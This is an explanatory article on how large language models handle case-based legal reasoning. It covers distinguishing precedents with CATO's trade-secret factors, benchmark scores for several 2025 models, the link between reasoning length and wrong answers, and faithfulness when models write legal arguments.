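# How well language models distinguish precedents and weigh rival analogies

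## What it means to distinguish a case and weigh rival analogies

Case-based reasoning means deciding a new case by comparing it with cases already decided. Lawyers do this daily in England, the United States and other common-law countries, where judges' decisions make up much of the law. One side claims that an earlier case is like the present one and should govern it. The other points to a difference and claims that it justifies another result. People argue about right and wrong in much the same way, and researchers now test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also reason this way.

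### Precedent, analogy, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is an earlier decision that someone gives as a reason for deciding a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that a private person who decided something one way last year is free to reconsider, and looks back mainly because last year's decision was probably right. A common-law court treats the earlier ruling as part of the law and may have to follow it even while thinking it mistaken. Lawyers call this doctrine stare decisis, "standing by things decided". Its best defence is predictability rather than fairness, which alone would hardly require a judge to repeat a mistake. People can plan their affairs if they can guess what a court will do.

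The duty to follow a precedent holds only where the facts of the two cases are the same, and no two cases are exactly the same, if only because they involve different people at different times. A later court can avoid following a precedent in two ways. It can overrule the precedent, which means declaring it wrong and ending its force, but only some courts have that power, and a lower court can never overrule a higher one. It can also distinguish the precedent, which means accepting it as correct but holding that some difference in the new case justifies another result. Any court can do this, even with a decision of the highest court.

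A court's power to distinguish an earlier case has limits, however. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property he holds for someone else, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let this recipient keep the property because the loan is a new fact. But if both recipients acted in good faith, the court may not reach a different result on that ground alone. Doing so would amount to overruling the first decision, because it would imply that the first court got it wrong.

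Where no precedent covers the facts, a lawyer can still argue by analogy that a decided case is similar enough for the same reasons to apply. An analogy does not bind the judge, who weighs how close it is along with everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that if the law lets people consent to a tattoo, it is a short step to letting them consent to a decorative brand. Rival analogies arise when two or more earlier cases each resemble the new one in some respect but support opposite results.

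### Why likeness settles nothing by itself

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses a problem that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in the 1990s. Any two things have infinitely many similarities and differences, so anyone who argues by analogy needs some account of which similarities matter, and the comparison itself does not supply one. For example, a knife is like a gun when the question is about weapons, but like a teaspoon when it is about cutlery.

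The same problem arises within a single precedent. In a famous case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though the two had no contract. That decision could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The bottle fits all three descriptions, so a later lawyer has to choose among them by asking why the court decided as it did.

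Legal theorists disagree about where such reasons come from. Ronald Dworkin held that judges need principles of justice and fairness, and should prefer the reading of past cases that shows the law in its best light. Sunstein put more trust in judgments about particular cases, because people who would never agree on a theory of justice can often agree that two cases should be decided the same way. As Caputo notes, Sunstein later conceded that analogy requires some theory. This disagreement matters for testing language models, because anyone who marks an analogy right or wrong has already taken a view on which similarities count.

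### A dispute over a recipe

A firm guarded a secret recipe but also showed it to some outsiders. A rival now uses the recipe, and the firm sues. There are two precedents. In precedent A, a firm that had guarded its secret won against a rival that had bribed an employee to get it. In precedent B, a firm lost after taking no particular care to protect its secret and showing it to outsiders.

| Fact | Favours | Precedent A | Precedent B | New dispute |
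|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm guarded the secret | Firm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rival bribed an employee | Firm | Yes | No | No |
| Firm showed the secret to outsiders | Rival | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | | Firm won | Firm lost | Open |

Researchers in AI and law call a recurring kind of fact that favours one side a factor. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) uses a set of 26 factors for American trade-secret disputes, which includes all three facts in the table. The law makes these facts important. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has value because others do not generally know it. Bribery is a wrongful way to acquire it, but working it out independently is lawful. Guarding the recipe and showing it around therefore bear on whether it was still a secret, and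 the bribe bears on how the rival got it.

The argument follows a standard pattern, which *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes in its account of CATO, a 1990s program built to teach case-based argument. One side cites a precedent. The opponent distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, a case at least as similar to the current one that was decided the other way. The first side then replies.

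The firm first cites precedent A, where the winner had guarded its secret, as this firm did. The rival distinguishes A on two grounds, each of which weakens the comparison. The winner in A could point to a bribe and this firm cannot, so this firm has less in its favour. This firm has also shown its secret to outsiders, which the winner in A had not done, so it has more against it. A difference that helped the firm, such as an employee taking the recipe when leaving, would be no use to the rival. The rival then cites precedent B, where a firm that had shown its secret to outsiders lost. The firm distinguishes B because it guarded its secret and the loser in B did not.

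The firm will then look for facts that weaken the differences the rival has pointed out. If the outsiders had promised to keep the recipe confidential, showing it to them would look much less careless. If the rival got the recipe from one of them, knowing that this broke the promise, the absence of a bribe would also matter less, because the rival would still have obtained the recipe wrongfully. The dispute as described includes no such facts, so the rival's differences stand. Researchers use "significant distinction" to mean, roughly, a difference that a lawyer can press and that no other fact serving the same purpose explains away.

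Neither precedent settles who should win. On the facts in the table, the court in A had nothing to weigh on the rival's side, and the court in B had nothing to weigh on the firm's, so no court has yet had to decide whether guarding a secret counts for more than showing it to outsiders. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explains that there are usually reasons on both sides of an issue, that judges look to precedent to find which set is stronger, and that where no precedent exists they must state a preference, which then governs later cases. The court here could find for either side without contradicting A or B. (If the two precedents did clash on the same facts, rules of rank and date might break the tie; in *When Precedents Clash* (2024), the most recent decision of the highest court governs.) If a model's answer treats A or B as compelling the result, it misstates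 the precedents, even if a real court would have picked the same winner.

### A broken promise

People can distinguish cases without legal training. Suppose Maya promises to help a friend move house, but stops on the way to help the victim of a road accident and never arrives. Her friends excuse her. A week later, Tom breaks the same promise to the same friend to go to a better party, and he protests that everyone excused Maya.

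The two cases are nearly identical on the surface, and a similarity measure that counted shared details would put them close together. The one decisive difference is that an injured stranger's need can outweigh a friend's inconvenience, while Tom's wish for a livelier evening cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone faced with an analogy like Tom's in ordinary moral argument can accept it, distinguish the cases, or decide that the first judgment was mistaken. The third reply might be right if, for example, an ambulance crew was already at the roadside and Maya had no need to stay.

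A court that must follow a precedent cannot give that last reply. Moral comparison allows it, but is harder to grade because no recorded judgment settles whether Maya was rightly excused. A researcher who wants to test models on moral cases therefore needs another standard for the right answer.

### Guiding AI by decided cases

Lawyers who use language models need to know whether the models can argue from precedent. The question also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Caputo compares models to judges because both have to apply general instructions to situations that nobody foresaw. One leading alignment method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, trains a model on a written list of principles. But a model has to interpret a principle such as doing what is "good for humanity" using its training data, and developers cannot easily predict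 how it will do so. Decided cases might clarify such principles, as precedents clarify the vague words of a statute.

*Case Repositories* (2023), by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington, proposes supplementing written principles with a collection of judged cases. The process starts with real questions, such as one about legal strategy for a mobile game company. Experts say which facts would change their view of the best answer, for instance whether many of the users are minors. A language model then writes versions of the question that differ only in that fact, and members of the public judge possible answers to each. If their judgments change when the users are adults instead of children, a model trained on the collection should learn that age matters.

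Caputo is sympathetic but thinks the central problem is still open. The method varies only the facts that experts have already picked out. It offers no way to find other similarities that might matter, or to predict which ones a model will rely on in a new case. Sunstein raised the same difficulty. Caputo proposes that the public deliberate about which similarities should count, but this remedy still needs experiments.

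Caputo first wrote the essay in 2024, when the Washington group had not yet trained a model on its cases. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, have since tested a related idea by training small open models on a few simple safety rules paired with illustrative cases. These models resisted harmful requests better, and stayed more helpful on harmless ones, than the same models trained on long lists of detailed rules. The result is encouraging for the use of cases in training, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers measured what the models refused and answered, and a model can improve at both without comparing cases. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, included precedent among the legal methods that could guide AI systems, but thought that the systems of the time could not yet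 make the complex normative judgments involved.

### How researchers test the skill

A judgment that broad is hard to check, so most studies test some part of the skill. In terms of the recipe dispute, the parts are these:

- Spotting differences: noticing that precedent A involved a bribe and the new dispute does not.
- Judging their importance: seeing that the missing bribe matters and that the colour of the firm's vans does not.
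- Writing the argument: setting out the firm's or the rival's case in prose, without misreporting what the courts in A and B decided.
- Choosing between authorities: working out which decision governs when two of them conflict.
- Staying steady under irrelevant changes: giving the same verdict when B comes before A in the prompt, when the parties have other names, or when the user hints at a preferred answer.

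A model may do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a single score for "legal reasoning" can hide the difference.

In a typical test, researchers put the cases and a question into a prompt, give the same prompt to several models, and compare the replies with an answer key. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, ran a tightly controlled version. One program generated pairs of imaginary trade-secret cases, each with four factors, and another worked out the correct answers by fixed rules. The models had to list the differences that weaken the comparison, say whether a given difference can be emphasised or played down, and find all the significant differences, with 253 pairs for each task. For the second and third tasks, they also received a chart showing how each factor bears on the legal issues. Where a task called for a list, a model that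 found only three of four items scored zero.

A computed key of this kind gives a definite right answer, but only under the rules and chart that the researchers supplied, and the model does not have to find the factors in a long, untidy judgment. Other researchers take their key from real court decisions, which is closer to practice, but a model may have seen those decisions in training. Zhang and colleagues warn that in well-documented areas of law, a model can appear to reason when it is adapting a solution it has already seen. A third option is to have experts write the key or grade the replies, which suits written arguments, though experts do not always agree.

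Steadiness is the exception, because a researcher can measure it without an answer key. The researcher asks each question twice, with one irrelevant change the second time, and calculates the share of questions on which the verdict changes, called the flip rate. A low flip rate does not prove good judgment, because a model that found for the firm in every trade-secret case would have a flip rate of zero.

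## Finding the differences that matter

Computer programs were generating arguments from precedent decades before language models existed. The vocabulary of factors and distinctions comes from two of them, HYPO and CATO. The most exact test of whether a language model can find a significant distinction uses rules adapted from CATO.

### From HYPO to CATO

Kevin Ashley built HYPO in the 1980s as a doctoral student of Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. The program generated arguments about American trade-secret disputes from a stock of 33 cases. Cases that courts treat as alike may look nothing like each other, a difficulty for HYPO's designers that Bench-Capon describes in *HYPO'S Legacy*, a survey of the program's influence. In one line of decisions, courts classed a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn with a car because all were dangerous without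 looking it. A program that compared everyday facts would have found almost nothing in common among them.

Ashley and Rissland therefore described cases by 13 "dimensions", aspects that bear on the legal question. A typical dimension is a scale that most favors the firm at one end and its rival at the other. For example, the more people a firm has told its secret, the weaker its case against the rival. The scale for security measures had eight levels. Bribery is unusual because it can only favor the firm. A rival's bribe helps the firm's case, but if the rival paid none, the dimension doesn't apply and the rival gets no credit. In *Distinguishing*, Ashley (1987) used dimensions to define distinctions as factual differences that connect to a justification for treating two cases differently.

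HYPO also ranked precedents by how close they were to the new case. One precedent is closer than another only if it shares everything the other shares with the new case, and something more. If we apply this test to the recipe dispute, using factors instead of dimensions, neither precedent is closer, because the new dispute shares the guarding of the secret with precedent A and the showing of it to outsiders with precedent B.

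Ashley then moved to Pittsburgh, where he and Vincent Aleven built CATO for law students. They replaced the scales with the 26 factors, each of which is simply present or absent, and analysed 148 cases in these terms. Factors make comparison easy, since two cases become two short lists. They also throw away degree. A firm that showed its recipe to two suppliers and a firm that showed it to two hundred strangers can both receive the factor "secrets disclosed to outsiders", and whoever codes the case decides where the line falls. (Whether a language model can do that coding from a judge's own prose is a separate problem.)

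CATO's other innovation was a chart, the factor hierarchy, with factors at the bottom, broader concerns above them and five legal issues at the top. Bribery and deception both bear on whether the rival used questionable means, which in turn bears on the issue of whether the rival acquired the secret improperly. A student can use the chart to answer a distinction. If the precedent's winner had a helpful fact that the new case lacks, the student looks for a "sibling", another fact under the same concern that can take its place. Bench-Capon adds that the distinction remains significant if the student finds only a "cousin", a fact related higher up the chart. According to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), by Ashley and Aleven, CATO also blocked interpretations that other factors strongly contradicted.

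Henry Prakken, who works on AI and law at Utrecht and Groningen, calls both programs rhetorical systems because they generated debates without deciding who should win. In CATO, one advocate could emphasise a difference while the opponent downplayed it, and students had to learn both moves. But grading a language model automatically requires a rule for deciding whether the difference is significant after both advocates have argued.

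### The rules, applied to the recipe

Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes Ashley, published such rules in March 2026. They start with two lists of factors, one for the new case and one for a precedent whose winner is known. A factor is a distinction in either of two situations:

- It appears only in the precedent and favours the side that won there.
- It appears only in the new case and favours the side that lost in the precedent.

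Let N be the factors of the new case, P the factors of the precedent, and w the side that won the precedent. A factor is a distinction if it is in P but not N and favours w, or if it is in N but not P and favours w's opponent.

In the recipe dispute, the rules pick out the same two differences that the rival raised against precedent A. The factor "bribed employee" appears only in A and favours A's winner, while "secrets disclosed to outsiders" appears only in the new dispute and favours the side that lost in A.

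Each link in the chart is strong or weak, and a path from a factor up to a concern is strong only if every link along it is strong. A weak path is blocked when the same case contains a factor for the other side with a strong path to the same concern. A factor gives effective support to a concern if its path is strong, or if its path is weak but not blocked.

A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports a concern that no fact on the same side in the other case effectively supports. A lawyer can downplay it if a different fact on the same side in the other case effectively supports the same concern. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

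Suppose the chart links the bribe to only one broader concern, improper means, and nothing else in the new dispute suggests that the rival got the recipe improperly. The rival's lawyer can then emphasise the bribe by arguing that the firm in A won against a cheat, while this firm faces an honest competitor. The firm cannot rebut this, so the bribe is a significant distinction.

If we add the fact that the rival sent someone into the firm's kitchen posing as a food inspector, and that person copied down the recipe, the firm has a reply. Deception supports the same concern as bribery, so the firm can say that both defendants got the secret by improper means and that the particular trick makes no difference. The bribe is still a distinction because it appears only in A, but the firm can downplay it, so it is no longer significant.

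Blocking can reverse the result again. Suppose the rival had also worked out the recipe by analysing a jar from a shop, which is lawful. Bench-Capon cites deception combined with reverse engineering as an example where it may be hard to say whether questionable means are present, and where there may be no general answer. Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, the answer depends on the strengths of the links on the chart. If deception had a strong link to improper means, nothing could block it. If its link were weak and reverse engineering had a strong one, the analysis of the jar would block the deception, so the firm would lose its reply and the bribe would be significant again.

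When the chart has only one concern, emphasising and downplaying the bribe are opposites, so a model has only one question to answer. The real chart is harder because a factor may feed into several concerns and issues. A lawyer may then be able to emphasise a distinction under one heading while the opponent downplays it under another, and such a distinction is not significant under the rules. One adequate substitute anywhere above the factor is enough to make the distinction not significant, so a model has to follow every path upwards before it can safely answer.

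### Six models on the three tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave the models lists of factor codes such as F6(p), where p shows that the factor favours the plaintiff, instead of stories about the facts. They drew the factors from CATO's set and built separate items for each task, making sure that some involved blocking and others gave an opening to downplay a distinction. The prompts contained the relevant definitions, a step-by-step procedure, one worked example and, where a task needed the chart, a text diagram of it. A patient person with no legal training could have done the tasks by hand. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply a system of rules explained in the prompt, not its knowledge of trade-secret law.

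The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each model answered all 253 items for each task.

| Model (2025 version) | Listing the distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August) | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
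| Qwen3-235B, reasoning (July) | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May preview) | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning (July) | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

Every model listed the distinctions perfectly, even one that wrote no reasoning first. The cases had already been coded, so the models only had to compare two lists and keep the differences that favoured the right side. Their scores diverged when they had to use the chart, and fell sharply when they had to use it for every distinction in an item.

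These scores are for 2025 models, and there appears to be no published rerun on the much stronger models of late 2026. Zhang and Ashley returned to CATO's factors that October in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, but they studied the internal activations of three small open models and did not repeat the test.

The two Qwen models, which share a family and size, give the clearest evidence about what reasoning contributes. The reasoning version scored 78.66% on judging one distinction and 33.99% on finding all the significant ones, while the other version scored 30.04% and zero. The two also differ in their training, so the written steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is very large, and writing down intermediate results ought to help a model follow paths through a chart.

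The middle column is hard to interpret because the paper's stated measure does not match its published prompt. The measure requires two correct answers, one on whether a lawyer can emphasise the distinction and one on whether the opponent can downplay it. The prompt has the model give only one true-or-false verdict, on whether the distinction is significant. If the researchers graded that verdict, random guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 64.82% would then be only modestly better than guessing, and the non-reasoning Qwen's 30.04% would mean that it usually chose the wrong answer.

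### One item in detail

Zhang and colleagues quote parts of two models' reasoning on one item from the hardest task. The defendant had won the precedent, and both models correctly found four distinctions between it and the new case. Two were facts that favoured the defendant and appeared only in the precedent: the information concerned customers and suppliers, and the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum. The other two favoured the plaintiff and appeared only in the new case: the plaintiff was the only maker of the product, and the defendant's product was identical to it.

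The reasoning Qwen model restated its instructions repeatedly, then worked through the concerns one at a time. It correctly concluded that the public disclosure was not significant, since the new case also contained a disclosure made in negotiations, which supported the defendant on the same concern. gpt-oss-120b reasoned more briefly and made a mistake. It judged the identical product significant because it found no substitute for it in the precedent. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, and the chart links this fact to questionable means, and then to the issue of improper means. The identical product leads to the same issue, so under the rules the opponent can downplay it.

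The marking is fair as a test of following instructions, because the prompt told the model to check issues as well as concerns, but it is more doubtful as law. In gpt-oss-120b's explanation, the identical product was linked to the issue of improper means through the question of whether the defendant had used the information at all, while invasive techniques were linked to it through questionable means. The two facts are therefore something like cousins, and on Bench-Capon's description of CATO, that relation is too distant to downplay a distinction. A lawyer might well accept the model's conclusion that making an exact copy and breaking into a plant to get the information are different wrongs, and that proof of one does little to replace proof of the other. Anyone writing the rules for the answer key has to decide how far up the chart two facts can meet and still count as serving the same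 purpose, and Zhang and colleagues chose a generous standard.

### Does a chain of steps explain the fall?

Zhang and colleagues think scores drop on the final task because the models can manage the separate steps but fail when they have to combine them. A simpler explanation may be that the task gives no credit for a partly correct list, so a model that judges single distinctions fairly well will still get many lists wrong. Similarly, a student who gets each sum right 80% of the time would get four in a row right only about 41% of the time, if the errors are independent.

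A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose each item contains four distinctions, as the published one does, and the model judges each independently. If its accuracy on a single distinction is p, it should get the whole list right with probability p⁴. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that is 0.6482⁴, or 17.7%. The last column below gives the number of independent judgments that would reduce the model's single-distinction accuracy to its actual score.

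| Model | Expected from four judgments | Actual | Judgments needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 11.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 38.3% | 34.0% | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.3% | 22.5% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 21.7% | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 23.3% | 17.7 |

Multiplying the accuracies on the individual steps gives a figure close to the actual score for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for both the reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen models. The non-reasoning Qwen model was expected to get about two of the 253 lists right and got none. These three results can be explained without assuming a special weakness at combining steps. gpt-oss-120b did somewhat worse than expected.

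GPT-5, however, found the full set of significant distinctions in 23% of items, when the expected rate was about 72%. A larger number of distinctions per item could not fully explain this gap. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions between them, and eight independent judgments at GPT-5's accuracy would still all be correct 52% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also falls far short of its expected rate, though by less.

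The calculation rests on assumptions that may be wrong. The number of distinctions surely varies from item to item. The models' perfect scores on listing distinctions suggest that they would also find them all here, but listing was all they had to do in that task. Errors within an item may not be independent either, since a model that misreads one link on the chart may misjudge several distinctions at once. But that would make the puzzle worse, because if errors cluster in the same items, more items will have no errors, and the score should be higher than p⁴.

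The weakest assumption is that a single judgment is equally hard in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues built different items for each task, and those in the final task may involve more paths or more blocking. To score 23% on four independent judgments, GPT-5 would need to get each one right about 69% of the time, compared with 92% when it judged one distinction alone. Harder items could produce that drop, and so could having to track many paths at once, which is what the researchers mean by a failure of integration. The published averages cannot separate these two explanations, but researchers could test them by asking about each distinction in the final task's items in a separate prompt. If GPT-5 then judged 92% of them correctly, the difficulty would lie in combining the judgments.

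GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 15 percentage points on single distinctions, yet on the final task they got 59, 57 and 55 lists right. The three models seem to share an obstacle, perhaps a large group of items that all of them got wrong.

One possible explanation for the collapse is the wording of the rules. For a fact that appears only in the new case, the model is instructed to look for a substitute in the precedent, but in a worked example in the paper's appendix, the search is in the new case itself. Although both methods give the same answer in that example, they would not in other cases. If the answer key followed a different rule from the prompt, a model that followed the prompt correctly would lose marks. However, GPT-5 scored 92% on single distinctions, where the same definitions applied, so a mismatch could explain the collapse only if it affected items in the final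 task much more often.

So the results support the researchers' interpretation better for the strongest models tested than for the weakest, but even for the strongest models, they don't rule out a more mundane explanation.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

The paper's title refers to a different finding, that models reasoned at greater length when they got the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens on wrong answers, 45% more than the 3,081 it averaged on right ones. On the final task, it used 20% more on wrong answers. The two gaps were 19% and 13% for gpt-oss-120b, and 18% and 5% for the reasoning Qwen model.

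This pattern is less consistent than the researchers claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers were only 3% longer on single distinctions and about the same length on the final task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers were slightly shorter, by 1% and 6%. GPT-5's 45% is based on only 20 errors in 253 single distinctions, so a few very long attempts could have raised the average.

Even where the pattern holds, it could have several causes. Hard items may lead to both long reasoning and mistakes, long reasoning may itself introduce mistakes, or a model may go wrong early and then write at length because it can't work out the answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers to mathematics problems tended to be longer than correct ones, but left open whether the length reflected harder problems or itself caused errors.

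In mathematics, problem difficulty cannot fully explain why wrong answers are longer. For *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small DeepSeek models answered each of 150 problems ten times, and researchers kept only the problems that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Wrong answers averaged over 5,500 tokens longer than right answers to the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made a similar comparison on puzzles, using models that included gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. On a visual puzzle task, failed attempts were longer than successful ones even after Wang controlled for the puzzle. On a test of relational reasoning, failed attempts came out longer or shorter depending on whether the statistical model included human data, and each AI model had made only five to eight errors.

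Errors may often cause the long reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most failures began early, and that the models then reasoned plausibly and at length from the initial mistake. If so, cutting the reasoning short would save money without correcting the answer.

But models also reach correct answers and then reason their way to wrong ones. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after each step of their reasoning and forced them to answer. Stopping each attempt at the first correct forced answer raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average, compared with letting the model finish. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it overstates the benefit of stopping early because it gives the model many chances to hit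 on that answer. Ordinary methods of stopping early removed much of the redundant reasoning but did not prevent the reasoning that led models from right answers to wrong ones. The main experiments used models that reason about images, although the researchers found the same effect in two text-only models.

How much an answer's length affects its accuracy depends on the model and the question. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in the longest tenth of its answers. A smaller Qwen3 reasoning model scored 84.4% in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions the model sometimes solved, attempts much shorter or much longer than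 its usual successful ones did worse.

These findings may not apply to trade secrets, but they show what the legal test would need. Zhang and colleagues compared average lengths across different items, so the models' wrong answers may simply come from the items with the most paths to trace. They could check by running each item many times and comparing the lengths of right and wrong attempts at the same item. Limiting the number of tokens on some runs would then show whether the extra reasoning does harm. Until someone does this, a long chain of reasoning from GPT-5 on such a question is a good reason to check its answer but not to shorten its reasoning, since Qwen's non-reasoning version did not find a single complete set of significant distinctions.

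## Reading cases and writing the distinguishing argument

None of those models had to read a case, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors. A lawyer starts from a judge's opinion and finishes with an argument, so a model doing the same work has to identify the factors in the opinion, compare them, and write the argument from that comparison.

### From an opinion to its factors

For decades, people identified the factors in each case by hand. Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, describes the labour of encoding enough legal knowledge as the big disadvantage of programs like HYPO, and as the reason language models look attractive. Researchers usually give a language model the text of a case and a list of factors, and ask which ones the text states or clearly implies. Gray, Savelka and colleagues, in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*,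 also used models to look for factors that nobody had listed. Later work from the same group estimates how strongly a factor is present, which could restore the difference between telling a secret to two suppliers and telling it to two hundred strangers.

Identifying factors in judicial opinions is difficult because a judge reports what each side alleged and what happened in other cases, as well as what the evidence showed. A sentence such as "the plaintiff says its engineer took a bribe, but no witness supports this" uses the vocabulary of bribery even though the factor is absent. Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, found general-purpose models hard to adapt to the related task of picking out the arguments in legal texts.

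*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* looks for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. A Tencent model wrote about 7,000 passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor, and about 900 with none. Two other models checked the labels, and a human audit of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. The researchers then recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and trained a simple classifier to detect from them whether a factor was present.

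On new passages, the classifier's AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. In the middle layer they tested, one well-chosen feature per factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95 and five gave about 0.99, while five random features gave between 0.53 and 0.58.

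This is weaker evidence of legal reading than it looks, because a classifier that counted only words and word pairs also scored almost perfectly. The passages' vocabulary was enough to identify their factors. The experiment shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the models use it when they compare cases. In the smallest model, the same feature best predicted both that a rival could have reverse-engineered the plaintiff's information and that a rival had done so. A lawyer needs to distinguish the two, since only the second describes something the rival did. The researchers suggest testing harder passages next, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

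### An argument in three steps

Once a model has the factors, it can argue in the same three steps that HYPO used and that the firm and its rival followed in the recipe dispute. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls such steps argument schemes, or templates for typical legal arguments. He thinks the old hand-built programs are outdated but their schemes still make good prompts.

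A set of three invented cases from his group shows what a model has to do:

| Fact | Favours | New case | First precedent | Second precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement did not say what was confidential | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff waived confidentiality | Defendant | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
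| Information could be reverse-engineered | Defendant | No | Yes | No |
| Plaintiff restricted disclosures to outsiders | Plaintiff | No | No | Yes |
| Winner | | Open | Plaintiff | Defendant |

The plaintiff cites the first precedent because the defendant in that case, like the current one, had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The defendant replies that the earlier plaintiff could also prove a bribe, and that the current plaintiff signed a vague agreement and then waived confidentiality. The defendant also cites the second precedent, where the agreement was equally vague and the plaintiff lost even though there had been a bribe. In rebuttal, the plaintiff points out that the defendant in the second precedent had not signed a nondisclosure agreement, while the current defendant had.

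An advocate can spoil this argument by misreading a case, for example by moving the bribe into the new dispute. The advocate could also omit a difference that matters, such as the waiver, or invent one, such as a promise of secrecy that appears in none of the three cases. Checking each sentence against the cases will catch the misreading and the invention. The omission is harder to catch because every sentence in the argument may be true.

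Ashley, of the University of Pittsburgh School of Law, presented a first trial with Morgan Gray and Li Zhang, *Generating Case-Based Legal Arguments with LLMs*, in Munich in March 2025. They wrote prompts that led models through the scheme, and people judged the results. The models could produce basic arguments with the right structure, but they sometimes relied on facts that were not in the cases and did not always stop when instructed to.

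### Wrong facts and missing facts

Human grading is slow, so the group automated it. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models sets of three invented cases, with roughly a dozen factors in each case. GPT-4.1 then read each argument the models wrote and listed the factors it attributed to each case, and a program compared those lists with the true ones. This tests faithfulness to the cases more directly than measuring persuasion does, because invented facts can be persuasive. Prakken describes an earlier experiment on persuasion, in which mock jurors found the allegations proven 80% of the time after reading ChatGPT's complaint and 88% of the time after reading a lawyer's.

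The table gives results from May 2025. The first two columns come from 30 sets of cases that supported an argument. The last column comes from 30 sets in which the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and the instructions for these were to decline.

| Model | Wrong factors per 100 true ones | True factors mentioned | Declined when no factor was shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 85% | 87% |
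| Llama 3 70B | 3.6 | 78% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8.6 | 73% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6 | 69% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 65% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.3 | 61% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0 | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 42% | 0% |

Wrong factors were uncommon. The two models built for reasoning, QwQ and the DeepSeek model, had the most. The score counts any factor that an argument gives to a case that lacks it, so it does not separate misreading from invention. The published examples are mostly misreadings. For instance, GPT-4o wrote that the defendant in the first precedent had known the information was confidential, which was not among that case's factors. The models seem to have confused their cases more than they made up facts, although either error would mislead a court.

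Omissions were far more common. Llama 3 8B did not mention that a former employee had brought development materials along in both the new case and the plaintiff's precedent. Its rebuttal also missed the useful difference that the plaintiff in the new case had restricted its disclosures to outsiders, while the losing plaintiff in the defendant's precedent had not. When the researchers reversed the order of the precedents and left each model to work out which one helped which side, the share of factors GPT-4o mentioned fell from 85% to 77%, while the share GPT-4o-mini mentioned rose from 42% to 50%.

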